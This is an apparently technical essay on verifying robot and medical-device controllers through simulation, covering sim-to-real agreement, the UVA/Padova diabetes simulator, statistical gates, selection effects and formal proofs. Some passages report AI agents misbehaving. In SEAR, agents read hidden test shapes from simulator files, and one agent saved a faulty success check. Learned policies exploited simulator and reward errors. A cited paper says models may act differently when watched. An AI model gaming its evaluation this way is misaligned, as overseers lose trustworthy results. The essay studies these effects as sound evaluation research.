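Recent papers report high correlations between simulated and real results. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) tested policies on deformable objects, and its lowest correlation was 0.897, even with many simulated episodes. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 for four policies on three tasks. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983, with a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.002, for six policies each tested in the same 90 situations.

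The correlation of 0.983 comes from only six policies, so its usual 95% interval extends from about 0.85 to 0.998. Each policy's success rate also has a standard error of up to about five percentage points, because it is based on 90 situations. The world model received the first image and the policy's complete sequence of actions, so the policy did not react to the predicted images as a closed-loop controller would.

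The absolute success rates agree less well. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success, except for one policy that did equally poorly in both. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher scores in simulation. Its test used 20 starting arrangements per task from the distribution on which the simulator was trained, which probably favoured agreement. A developer therefore can't assume that simulators generally underestimate real success.

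Neither r nor MMRV detects a consistent bias. Suppose three controllers fail in 1%, 2% and 4% of real runs, but in 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of simulated ones. The correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0, even though each simulated failure rate is a tenth of the real one. The mean bias error shows that the simulator overestimates the success rate by an average of 2.1 percentage points.

A bias that varies between controllers can also reverse the ranking of two controllers that perform similarly. If the simulator underestimates one controller's success rate by 7 percentage points and another's by 14, and the first leads by less than 7 points in simulation, the second is better in reality. Agreement studies typically compare policies with very different success rates, whereas a controller change often alters the success rate only slightly. A study of this size can't confirm a difference of one failure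 in a thousand.

Some of the disagreement between simulated and real results is due to chance rather than a fault in the simulator. *RoboWorld* (2026) simulated a public comparison of eight policies and found that the correlation with the real ranking rose with the number of trials. Real scenes are also difficult to recreate precisely, so *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked its simulator against reality on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded in both simulation and reality and a third failed in both, which is encouraging but not much evidence.

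### The diabetes simulator that replaced animal trials

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas combines a glucose sensor under the skin, an insulin pump and a controller that sets the dose. A bad controller can give too much insulin and cause hypoglycaemia, a dangerously low glucose level. Developers used to test new controllers on animals before trying them on patients.

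*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova (UVA/Padova). In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of insulin controllers. That April, the agency approved a clinical trial of a new controller based on simulated tests alone.

The simulator has four parts: a patient, a sensor, a controller and a pump. The patient model tracks glucose and insulin through the stomach, gut, liver, blood and other tissues, and has 26 free parameters. Different parameter values produce 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) who span the variation that doctors see in real patients. The sensor model reproduces the lag, calibration errors and noise of three commercial sensors, and the pump model covers two pumps. According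 to *Diabetes Technology*, a day of automatic control takes less than two seconds to simulate.

One argument for accepting the simulator, made by Kovatchev and colleagues, is that 300 virtual patients represent the differences between patients better than a small animal trial does. A simulator also allows tests that nobody could perform on a person, such as one in which the pump jams and delivers its whole reservoir of 300 units at the maximum rate. In a virtual patient who is highly sensitive to insulin, glucose then falls from 110 to 70 mg/dl, the lower end of the target range, in 37.5 minutes. The same fall takes more than two hours in a patient with very low sensitivity. The controller's designers can use such figures to decide how quickly an alarm has to work.

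Kovatchev and colleagues report several comparisons with real data:

- The virtual children and adults had the same spread of responses to a correcting dose of insulin as real patients.
- The simulator reproduced glucose records from children in a clinical study.
- It reproduced records of adults in whom doctors had deliberately induced moderate hypoglycaemia.
- The simulated errors of one sensor resembled those of 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients.

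A statistical test found no significant difference between the real and simulated sensor errors (p > 0.46), but that doesn't prove they were the same. For example, readings 20 to 30 mg/dl too low made up 2.9% of real errors and 1.9% of simulated ones. None of these comparisons tested whether the simulator could predict what would happen to patients under a new controller.

According to Kovatchev (2019), the acceptance covered only the simulator's approximation of human glucose and insulin use, sensor performance and insulin delivery under the skin. The original paper calls simulation "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials". A good result allowed a supervised trial in which doctors could intervene, and that trial then had to provide the evidence for wider use.

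The first clinical results supported that decision. In *Multinational study of subcutaneous model-predictive closed-loop control in type 1 diabetes mellitus*, Cobelli, Maran and colleagues (2010) tested a controller designed entirely with the 300 virtual patients. Compared with the patients' standard treatment, it reduced overnight episodes of low glucose from 23 to 5 and increased time within the target range from 64% to 78% of the night.

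Later trials showed that the simulator underestimated hypoglycaemia, the harm the tests were most concerned with. *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* (Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues, 2014) reports that real patients under automatic control had hypoglycaemia much more often than the virtual ones. The simulator was still used to design a controller that improved on standard treatment, which was possible because a simulator can identify the better treatment even when it gets the rate of harm wrong.

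Part of the explanation may lie in the original data. According to Visentin's doctoral thesis, the model of glucose dynamics came from measurements of 204 healthy people. Healthy people's glucose seldom falls as low as that of a patient who has received too much insulin. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) describes a revised version with a better model of low glucose, which the developers submitted to the FDA in 2013. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* reports that insulin's effect now varied non-linearly below a certain glucose level, that the model included glucagon (a hormone that raises glucose), and that the developers adjusted how much insulin each virtual patient took for a meal. Visentin and colleagues then found that the new version matched the glucose records from a clinical trial.

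Kovatchev and colleagues noted another limitation in 2009. Their virtual patients responded to insulin in the same way all day, because nobody had good enough data on the daily variation. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that, as a result, the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner in the 2008 and 2013 versions. Visentin, Campos-Náñez and colleagues (2018) added the variation from clinical data in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*. The older versions could be adequate for testing a controller's response to one meal, but they could not test whether it coped with a patient who needs more insulin in the morning than at noon.

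The FDA's 2023 guidance on computer models in applications for medical devices, which draws on the engineering standard ASME V&V 40, makes this dependence on the intended use explicit. It asks developers to state the question that the model will help answer and exactly what part the model will play. They then rate the risk of relying on the model, based on how much it influences the decision and how harmful a wrong decision would be. A higher risk calls for stronger evidence. That evidence includes checks that the software solves its equations correctly, comparisons with real measurements, estimates of uncertainty, and an argument that the comparisons are relevant to the intended use. For the warehouse robot, comparisons at 1.5 m/s on a dry floor would be poor support for using simulation as the only evidence of how the robot behaves at 2.0 m/s on a damp floor.

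### Correcting a biased simulator with paired trials

A developer who can't remove the simulator's bias may still be able to measure it. Badithela and colleagues present a method called SureSim, which combines many simulated trials with a few real ones to estimate a robot's average real-world score. The evaluator draws n + N situations at random, simulates all of them, and also runs n of them, chosen at random, on the real robot. If Yᵢ is the real score in situation i and fᵢ the simulated one, the estimate is

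μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (i = 1 to n) (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + 1/(n + N) Σ (i = 1 to n + N) fᵢ.

The first term, called the rectifier, is the average real score minus the average simulated score in the paired trials. It corrects the second term, which is the average of all the simulated scores. Suppose a robot averages 0.80 over 760 simulated situations. In the 60 of these that it also faced in reality, it averaged 0.70 in the real trials and 0.78 in simulation. The rectifier is −0.08, so the estimated real score is 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72.

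SureSim gives a confidence interval that is valid for a finite number of trials, however biased the simulator is. A poor simulator makes the interval wider. The guarantee requires that all the situations, real and simulated, come from the same distribution.

In the first experiment, a robot arm had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate. Badithela and colleagues tested how well it handled other objects, using about 120 items, mostly toy food and kitchenware. A complete success scored 1, and a successful grasp alone scored 0.5. They averaged each object's real score over five starting positions, so 60 paired trials required 300 attempts by the real arm. They averaged each simulated score over 100 runs, with starting positions varied slightly around the real ones. The correlation between the real and simulated scores was 0.72.

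With the 60 real scores alone, the 90% confidence interval was 0.187 wide. When Badithela and colleagues added 700 simulated objects, it narrowed to 0.16. The width of such an interval is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so reaching 0.16 with real trials alone would have taken about 82 of them. They report that SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25% in this experiment, and by over 20% in a second experiment with the general-purpose policy π0, where the correlation was 0.59.

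These savings are modest for hundreds of extra simulations, and running more would not have increased them much. As N grows, the uncertainty in the average simulated score shrinks toward zero, but the uncertainty in the rectifier stays the same because it depends only on the n pairs. In a check with up to 50,000 simulated trials, the interval stopped narrowing noticeably within the first 5,000.

How low this floor lies depends on the correlation ρ between the paired scores. If real and simulated scores have the same variance σ², their difference has variance

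Var(Y − f) = 2(1 − ρ)σ².

This is less than σ², the variance of the real scores alone, only if ρ is above 0.5. With a weaker correlation, the correction adds more uncertainty than the simulations remove.

π0 provided an example of such a failure. The correlation of 0.59 came from tests with four starting positions. When Badithela and colleagues left out the fourth, where the robot succeeded less often, the correlation fell to about −0.05, and SureSim did no better than the real trials alone. The policy, the robot and the simulator had not changed. The simulator could apparently recognise the difficult position but couldn't predict which attempts would fail from the easy ones. A correlation measured on a broad mixture of situations may therefore be useless for a narrower question.

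The extra simulated objects may also have a different distribution from the real objects, which were a separate collection. The simulated ones came from a library of digital models, which Badithela and colleagues filtered to exclude types without a real counterpart. If the library's objects are easier to grasp, the average simulated score is too high, and the rectifier does not correct for this because the pairs contain only objects from the real collection.

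For a safety gate, a bigger limitation is that SureSim estimates an average. The missing brake delay adds almost the same 5 cm to every stop by the candidate, so a few paired stops are enough to correct the average stopping distance, but not the failure probability. Even if 60 paired stops all have the same outcome in reality and in simulation, the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence is that the two disagree in up to 4.9% of stops. The real failure probability could therefore exceed the simulated one by nearly five percentage points, and running more simulations would not reduce that margin.

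### Adding the measured mismatch to the model

An earlier method puts the measured gap into the simulator. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, proceed as follows:

1. They send the robot to a random position, give it a random command, and compare its state after one time step with the model's prediction.
2. They repeat this N times and record the largest mismatch, Λ.
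3. They add a random disturbance to every step of the model, drawn uniformly from all disturbances no larger than Λ.
4. They run the controller in many random scenarios in this noisier model and check that it stays safe.

The scenario theorem then limits how often a new mismatch from the same sampling procedure will exceed Λ.

The experiments tested the method on a four-legged robot and on a small wheeled robot in the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech laboratory that researchers can use remotely. Both robots were simulated with the same simple model, a point that moves forward and turns. For the wheeled robot, 600 observations gave a Λ of 0.198, which should cover at least 99.5% of one-step mismatches at 95% confidence. A larger set of 2,400 observations was consistent with that. The four-legged robot had 100 observations, enough to cover at least 97% of mismatches at the same confidence.

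Each robot then had to reach a goal within 200 steps without hitting an obstacle. Akella and colleagues tried at least ten versions of the controllers and ran 500 random scenarios in each verification. The controllers they chose had at least a 99% chance of success in the noisy model, at 95% confidence. (A figure caption gives 300 trajectories instead of 500, which would also be enough for this claim.) On the hardware, the wheeled robot succeeded in all 40 tests and the four-legged robot in all 10, without further tuning.

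These successes are consistent with the 99% claim but do not establish it. By the zero-failure bound, 40 tests without a failure show on their own only that reliability is at least about 93%, at 95% confidence, and 10 show only that it is at least about 74%. Any stronger conclusion about the real robots depends on whether results from the noisy model carry over to the hardware.

A bound that holds for 99.5% of single time steps need not hold throughout a run. If violations were independent, the bound would hold for all 100 steps of a run with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. For 200 steps, the figure is 37%. With the 97% bound for the four-legged robot, it is about 5% for 100 steps. If violations are not independent, the guarantee is even weaker, because the 0.5% risks could add up to as much as a 50% chance of at least one violation in 100 steps.

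Another problem is that the noisy model draws a new, independent disturbance at each step, so most of the errors cancel out, while real errors often persist. For example, a robot might drift sideways by up to 1 mm per step. If the drift is independent and uniform between −1 and 1 mm, its total after 100 steps has a standard deviation of about 6 mm. If a worn wheel always pulls the robot 1 mm to the left, the total is 100 mm. Both cases stay within the same one-step bound, but random sampling would practically never produce the second. A feedback controller would correct some of this drift, though perhaps not enough near an obstacle.

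The observations may also come from situations unlike those the controller will face. Akella and colleagues measured the mismatch at random positions and with random commands, but a controller that steers between obstacles may spend much of its time turning sharply, where the simple model could be less accurate than average.

In other respects, the noisy model may be harsher than reality. Λ combines position error in metres with heading error in radians. At its top speed of 0.2 m/s, the wheeled robot travels less than 7 mm in one step, so a disturbance close to 0.198 is far larger than a normal movement. This might explain why the controllers did so well on the hardware. But the argument still has a gap, because nobody has shown that large independent disturbances cover every effect of smaller persistent ones.

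### Measuring the gap over whole runs

Comparing complete runs avoids the step-by-step problem. The operator of the warehouse robot could mark a line on the floor of an empty aisle, put a foam barrier behind it, and have the candidate stop the robot 299 times from 2.0 m/s under varied conditions. For each stop, the operator would measure the delay and friction, simulate a stop with the same values, and subtract the simulated stopping distance from the real one. Each difference covers the whole stop, so it includes the effect of persistent errors.

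Suppose the largest difference is 6 cm. By the same reasoning as for the worst run, we can be 95% confident that at most 1% of future stops under these conditions will exceed the simulated distance by more than 6 cm. The operator can allow for this by requiring the simulated robot to stop within 1.04 m instead of 1.1 m. The candidate exceeds 1.04 m in about 1.3% of simulated stops. The real robot can overrun 1.1 m only if the simulated stop is longer than 1.04 m or the difference is more than 6 cm, so the probability of an overrun is at most 1.3% + 1%, or 2.3%.

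If the operator lowers the speed to 1.91 m/s, every simulated stop within the original ranges is shorter than 1.04 m. The bound on the failure probability then falls to 1%, provided the gap is no larger at the lower speed. More simulation can't reduce the bound further, because the remaining 1% comes from the limited number of real stops.

Without a simulator, 299 clean stops at 1.91 m/s would also show a failure probability below 1%. Measuring the gap lets one set of trials support decisions about several speeds and floors, but only if the gap is similar in conditions that the trials did not include.

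Finding the cause of the gap can justify a more precise claim. If the differences are close to 5 cm at 2.0 m/s and 3.7 cm at 1.5 m/s, slow brakes are a plausible explanation. An engineer can measure how a brake's force builds up over thousands of cycles on a test rig and add the result to the simulator. The remaining differences should then be smaller. Even so, 299 stops can't exclude a fault that affects one stop in a thousand, such as a brake that occasionally sticks. To rule one out, the operator needs about 3,000 real stops without a failure, or evidence about the brake itself that makes such a fault unlikely.

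## When the candidate is fitted to the test, or the check is wrong

The zero-failure bound assumes that someone chose the candidate before drawing its test runs. But an engineer or a learning algorithm often tries many versions and submits the one with the best results. This breaks the fifth premise, that nobody fitted the candidate to the test, and makes a run of tests without failures weaker evidence. It also threatens the fourth premise, that the check detects the harm that matters, because a search for high scores also finds behaviour that the check wrongly passes.

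### Picking a winner from many candidates

Suppose a tuning program produces 1,000 versions of a controller, each of which fails in 1% of runs. The probability that a version passes all of 299 runs is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%, so about 50 versions will have a perfect record despite their 1% failure rate.

The simplest remedy is to test the chosen version again on random draws that weren't used to choose it. If all 50 versions were retested with new random seeds, only two or three would pass again. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes a similar rule for language-model systems. The best candidate is chosen on half of the test items and accepted only if it also beats the current version on the other half.

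Confirmation loses its force if the engineer submits another version after every rejection. To correct for this, the gate can divide its permitted error among the submissions. With a total of 5% and at most 1,000 submissions, each gets 0.005%, and ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 986 clean runs instead of 299. If nobody knows how many submissions there will be, submission number k can receive

α_k = 6δ/(π²k²),

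which adds up to δ over an endless series. For δ = 5%, the first submission needs 348 clean runs and the tenth needs 806. In a fast simulator this correction costs little. *Conservative Meta-Agent Search* (2026) sets out both ways of dividing the error, and splits each share again among the candidates compared in one round. Its guarantee requires the candidates to be fixed before the test sample is drawn, and its own gate does not meet the conditions.

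Engineers who can't run fresh trials may reuse a fixed set of test cases. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a review of robots that improve themselves, warn that even held-out cases lose their validity when their results are used repeatedly to choose between candidates. *Scale and Selection* (2026) shows how much the number of cases matters. In that study, an AI agent spent 30 rounds revising the software around a simulated robot's language model. A revision replaced the current version only if it scored higher on the same cases. The starting version succeeded in 51% of held-out cases.

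| Cases used for selection | Success on those cases, first to final version | Final version's success on held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% to 70% | 54% |
| 20 | 40% to 55% | 51% |
| 100 | 41% to 60% | 67% |

With ten cases, an apparent gain of 40 percentage points fell to three on held-out cases. Selection doesn't always inflate results this much. In *DynaHarness* (2026), another system that revises a robot agent's software, the selected version gained 14.25 points during development and 14.375 on new starting states.

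Fresh draws from the same ranges still leave out conditions such as the wet floor, so the test also needs held-out perturbations that neither the developers nor the learning algorithm ever see. Luo and colleagues report that in one simulated robotics benchmark, coding agents that had improved on tests they could query lost 19 to 41 points out of 100 under hidden perturbations.

Keeping test conditions hidden takes some care when the developer is an AI agent with access to files. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that write and revise robot control code. They divided the random starting states of each simulated task into three sets. The agent used the first set freely and received scores on the second during development. It never saw the third, which a separate judge used to grade the frozen program once. Some agents still found ways around the separation,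 such as reading the shapes of objects from the simulator's files.

### Tuning up to the limit

Drawing fresh perturbations for each candidate does not prevent optimisation from using up the safety margin. Suppose the warehouse operator wants the fastest acceptable speed and tests speeds from 2.00 to 2.10 m/s in steps of 0.01, with 299 fresh runs at each. All these speeds exceed 1.988 m/s, the highest speed at which the robot always stops in time within the original ranges of delay and friction. There is about a 70% chance that the fastest speed with no overruns in its 299 runs is 2.03 m/s or more. At 2.03 m/s, about one stop in 350 overruns, compared with one in 4,300 at 2.00 m/s.

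An operator who calculates the worst case directly avoids this selection effect and chooses 1.988 m/s, but that speed leaves no margin for anything the simulator omits. The gradual build-up of brake force alone would make about one stop in 150 overrun. At 1.90 m/s, the robot would still stop in time under every tested combination, even with this gradual build-up.

The operator can leave a margin by tightening the limit before tuning begins, for example from 1.1 m to 1.04 m. A small penalty for long stops is less reliable, because a gain in speed may outweigh it during tuning.

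### Learned controllers and errors in the simulator

A learning algorithm can raise its score by moving towards situations where the simulator is too favourable. Luo and colleagues describe this effect in PlayWorld, which trains robot policies inside a learned world model. After enough training inside the model, the predicted reward could keep rising while success on the real robot fell, because the policy specialised to small prediction errors.

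Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, isolated the mechanism in a small mathematical example. An action of size a has the true effect a − ca², so stronger actions have diminishing returns. A model fitted only to weak actions predicts a straight line and overestimates the effect of strong ones. With c = 0.35 and 256 search steps, the model overestimated the selected policy's success rate by 40.8 percentage points. Giving the search fresh random draws from the model did not reduce the gap, which was then 41.9 points. When c was zero and a straight line was correct, the gap was less than half a point with or without fresh draws.

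Fresh seeds therefore protect against lucky draws but do not correct the simulator's errors. Earlier measurements of the reality gap may also not apply to a newly optimised controller. If 299 real stops show that the simulator is at most 6 cm off for one candidate, a controller optimised afterwards may brake in a way that makes the error larger. The operator would need new paired trials with the final controller, particularly in situations where it scored unusually well in simulation.

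### Volkswagen's test-recognition software

A controller can also pass by recognising the test. US regulators relied on a laboratory test to check diesel cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs. In this test, the car follows a fixed speed pattern on rollers. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that software in some Volkswagen diesels detected the test from the steering angle, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road, where emissions were up to 40 times the legal limit. Repeating the laboratory test would have shown low emissions again.

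Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. In their 2014 results, one Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. After the scandal, the EPA told manufacturers that it might test any car under other driving conditions that occur in normal use. Since September 2017, the European Union has required new car models to pass an on-road test as well as the laboratory one. The on-road test at first allowed emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

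On-road testing removed the fixed speed pattern and added traffic, hills and weather. But the European rules still restrict temperature, altitude and driving style, and software can behave differently outside those limits. In July 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a Volkswagen software update that kept exhaust cleaning fully effective only between 15 and 33 °C.

Other features can also distinguish a simulation from a real run, such as perfectly regular sensor timing or an obstacle that always appears at 1.1 m. A learned controller can come to depend on these regularities without anyone intending to cheat. Engineers can vary them from run to run and compare the candidate's commands in matched simulated and real stops. AI models can also behave differently when they perceive that they are in training or under oversight, according to *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving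 AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026).

### A check that passes failures

Every count of clean runs depends on the program that labels them clean. If that program misses half of all failures at random, 299 clean runs rule out failure rates above 2%, instead of above 1%. If it misses a whole type of failure, such as a load sliding off the robot, the runs put no limit on how often that type occurs.

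SEAR is an extreme example. In one part of the study, the agents practised on simulated scenes without the judge and had to assess their own success. Luo and colleagues report that one agent saved a faulty success check, and 91% of the 699 later runs that the check passed had actually failed. That agent finished with 4.6% success, while two comparable agents without the faulty check reached 15.5% and 23.6%. Three agents are too few to measure the harm precisely, but because the check was saved in the agent's library, the agent could repeat the mistake in later tasks.

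An independent reviewer who looked at two randomly chosen passed runs would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one error by this check. Showing that fewer than 1% of passed runs are really failures takes more work, because the reviewer must examine 299 passed runs without finding an error. The reviewer also needs a source of evidence other than the one the check uses. If both rely on a camera that can't see the robot's deck, both will miss a fallen load.

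Errors in checking software are fairly common. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared automatic checks with a reference assessment on 450 simple office-software tasks and traced 76 disagreements to faults in the checks. To test a check, engineers can plant known failures, such as simulated stops that end 1 cm beyond the obstacle line, and confirm that the check rejects them.

Learned checks are harder to inspect, and training can exploit their errors. *CriticHack* (2026) compared two learned visual rewards by training robot-arm policies on each. In 120 rounds of real trials, the policy trained on one reward handled the wrong object in 26 rounds where the other did not, and the reverse happened in nine. Both kinds of training raised the success rate, from 10.8% to 17.5% and 20.0%, so an operator who looked only at overall success could have missed the difference in wrong-object errors.

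### What a gate gains and what it rejects

Robot studies support testing changes before accepting them, although most measure task success instead of harm. In *Scale and Selection*, accepting every revision made the robot agent worse within ten rounds. Keeping only winning revisions, with 100 cases per round, raised its score from 51% to 67%. The starting version scored 51%, so the 16-point gain is relative to making no changes.

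Robo-COP is a closer comparison. It fine-tunes a robot's policy during deployment and keeps an update only after verifying an improvement. According to Luo and colleagues, it reached 73.8% success in simulation, compared with 65.8% for fine-tuning on a fixed schedule. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) reports that Robo-COP raised average success in held-out tests on three physical tasks from 38.3% to 50.0%. On one task, an update deployed without verification succeeded in 4 of 20 tests, compared with 8 of 20 for both the unchanged policy and Robo-COP, but chance could explain that difference.

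Gates also reject useful changes, especially when the test is small. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) measured this trade-off for language-model agents on three benchmarks:

- A rule that accepted any higher score from a single test accepted 24% to 41% of candidates that were no different from the current version.
- Requiring a large margin reduced this to about 3%. On two of the benchmarks, however, the rule kept only 14% to 21% of real gains of two tasks.
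- Requiring the win to repeat in a second test accepted 6% to 17% of unchanged candidates and kept 55% to 94% of those gains.

A gate can be so conservative that it accepts nothing. Ma and Wu compared two statistically valid gates on the same stream of 256 updates to a simulated pushing controller. With up to 2,000 test episodes per update, a gate based on Hoeffding's inequality admitted none, while a gate that counted the paired trials in which the old and new versions had different outcomes admitted 81 (31.6%). With 20,000 episodes, the Hoeffding gate still admitted none and the paired gate admitted 229, and neither made an observed error.

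The difference arises because the conservative gate, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, allows for variation even when both versions have the same outcome in every paired trial, while the other gate counts disagreements. Suppose an update leaves an old skill unchanged, so that the versions never disagree. In one of Ma and Wu's settings, showing that success on that skill has fallen by no more than five percentage points takes 4,229 pairs with Hoeffding's inequality but only 117 with the count of disagreements.

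A gate's value also depends on the changes it receives. In a separate experiment where accepted updates affected later ones, the less conservative gate finished with 59.6% success, compared with 31.4% for a controller that never changed. Accepting every update led to 100% success when training also replayed data from old tasks, but only 28.1% with direct fine-tuning. The experiment used a one-step simulation with easy tasks, so it is weak evidence about how strict a gate on a real robot should be. The warehouse loses some deliveries if the gate wrongly rejects a speed increase, but someone may be injured if it wrongly accepts one.

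### False acceptances over many changes

A low error rate per decision can still make an error likely over a series of decisions. If a gate accepts 5% of the unsafe candidates it receives, the chance that it accepts at least one is 64% after 20 unsafe candidates and 99% after 100. The shrinking shares α_k prevent this by keeping their total below δ, but later tests have to be longer.

Small permitted losses can add up even if every gate decision is correct. If each new version may succeed up to five percentage points less often than its predecessor, ten changes could lower the success rate by 50 points. Comparing every version with the original instead can miss the loss of a later improvement. Ma and Wu give the example of success rates that go from 30% to 90% and then to 26%. The last version is within five points of the first but has lost the whole improvement. They therefore keep a reference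 version for each task and replace it only when the test data show that the new one is at least as good.

### A theorem about the limits of gates

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can keep its total risk bounded while it goes on accepting useful changes forever. Let δ_n be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step n, and let TPR_n (the true positive rate) be the probability that it accepts a safe one. The two requirements are

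Σ δ_n < ∞ and Σ TPR_n = ∞.

The paper, a single-author preprint from March 2026, claims that no gate can meet both if it works as a classifier, which computes some features of the changed controller and predicts from them whether it is safe. The theorem has four main conditions:

- The features of safe and unsafe candidates overlap, so no range of values contains only safe candidates.
- The difference between the two distributions, measured by a quantity called the Rényi divergence, is finite.
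- The distributions stay the same from step to step.
- δ_n falls at least as fast as c/nᵖ, for some p greater than 1.

Under these conditions, constants C and β exist, with β between 0 and 1, such that

TPR_n ≤ C · δ_n^β.

To accept fewer unsafe candidates, the classifier must accept a narrower range of feature values, which also excludes safe candidates. For a suitable choice of β, the right-hand side has a finite sum, so the gate eventually almost stops accepting changes. Scrivens concedes that the argument does not cover some sequences of δ_n that fall more slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n).

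A second result covers a limited number of changes, N. If the features of safe and unsafe candidates follow normal distributions whose centres are Δ standard deviations apart, and the δ_n add up to B, the expected number of safe changes accepted is at most

N · Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With B = 1 and Δ = 1, the best classifier would accept about 9 of 100 safe changes, or 87 of a million.

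Scrivens contrasts classifiers with verifiers, which accept a change only after proving it safe. The main example starts from a controller known to be safe, with parameters θ₀ and a distance m to spare from the nearest obstacle. If changing the parameters by one unit moves the path by at most L, the verifier can accept every controller within m/L of θ₀. Within the original ranges, the warehouse robot always has at least 0.36 m to spare at 1.5 m/s. Up to 2.0 m/s, each extra metre per second adds at most 0.81 m to the stopping distance. The verifier can therefore accept any increase of less than about 0.45 m/s. It correctly rejects 2.00 m/s, but it also rejects 1.97 m/s, which is safe according to the formula.

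The theorem applies only partly to simulation testing. It fits a gate that always uses 299 runs, because the gate's chance of accepting a candidate that fails in 1% of runs stays the same. But an operator can test later candidates for longer. With the shares α_k and a total error of 5%, the thousandth candidate needs about 1,720 clean runs to rule out a 1% failure rate. A candidate that fails once in a million runs would pass that test 99.8% of the time. Both requirements can then hold, because longer tests separate safe from unsafe candidates more clearly, whereas the theorem assumes a limited separation. Scrivens also treats exhaustive simulation as one way to establish whether a candidate is actually safe, which the gate is meant to predict with less work.

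Longer tests can't reduce errors that affect every run. If the simulator never produces a wet floor or the check never detects a fallen load, some unsafe candidates will pass however many runs the operator adds. The probability δ_n then stops falling, and the risk accumulates with each new change.

The verifier's zero error rate also holds only if L is correct, and only for the scenarios in the proof. In an experiment with the language model GPT-2, Scrivens estimated L from samples and multiplied it by five. A change counted as safe if prediction quality stayed above a threshold. All 50 tested changes inside the accepted region were safe, but that alone shows only that fewer than about 6% of changes there are unsafe, at 95% confidence.

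The comparison also counts accepted changes without measuring how much they improve the system. Every controller the verifier accepts lies within a fixed distance of the original, so the warehouse robot would never exceed about 1.95 m/s, however many changes passed. The operator could repeat the calculation from a faster controller, but at 1.90 m/s only 7 cm of margin remains, which allows a further increase of less than 0.09 m/s.

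## Using simulated runs to find and check a proof

However many runs a test includes, it leaves nearly all combinations of delay and friction untried. *Simulation-Based Approaches for Verification of Embedded Control Systems* (Kapinski, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2016) describes a system tested this way as "almost everywhere, untested". Formal verification proves that a model satisfies a property for every case in a stated set. It therefore doesn't need the second of the six premises, which concerns the number of runs, but the ranges, the model and the property still have to be right.

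Simulated runs can show that a property is false before anyone tries to prove it, suggest the function a proof depends on, or serve as the centre of a region that contains all similar runs.

### A range proof for the warehouse robot

The proof for the stopping formula takes a few lines of interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Here, the delay ranges from 0.1 to 0.3 s and friction from 0.4 to 0.8.

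| | 2.0 m/s | 1.98 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance during the delay | 0.200 to 0.600 m | 0.198 to 0.594 m |
| Braking distance | 0.255 to 0.510 m | 0.250 to 0.500 m |
| Stopping distance | 0.455 to 1.110 m | 0.448 to 1.094 m |

At 2.0 m/s, the upper end exceeds the limit of 1.1 m. Delay and friction each appear only once in the formula, so one combination, τ = 0.3 s and μ = 0.4, reaches that upper end. At 1.98 m/s, the upper end is below the limit, which proves that the robot stops in time for every combination in the ranges. To extend the proof to the wet patch, where μ = 0.3, the operator would have to lower the speed to 1.81 m/s.

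The proof applies only to the formula, though, so it would still be valid if the software had the fault described earlier, which skips braking in a narrow band of delays. Proving the property for the full simulator would be more convincing but difficult, because a detailed simulator mixes differential equations with program code and tables of measured values. In 2016, Kapinski and colleagues at Toyota knew of no mature tool that could verify detailed industrial models of a controller together with its plant. Engineers therefore usually prove the property for a simpler model.

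### Searching before proving

Nobody can prove a false property, so it makes sense to first spend a few minutes searching for a simulated run that violates it. Kapinski and colleagues illustrate this with a controller that keeps a car engine's air-to-fuel ratio close to a target. The ratio had to stay within 2% of the target from one second after the controller entered its normal mode. The search could vary the engine speed, the driver's use of the throttle and an error of up to 1% in the ratio sensor.

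Three falsification tools found violations. Breach took about 30 s, RRT-REX an average of 325 s and S-TaLiRo about 400 s. A fourth tool, S3CAM, ran out of memory. It found a violation only after the engineers doubled the permitted sensor error and shortened the simulated time from 50 to 15 s.

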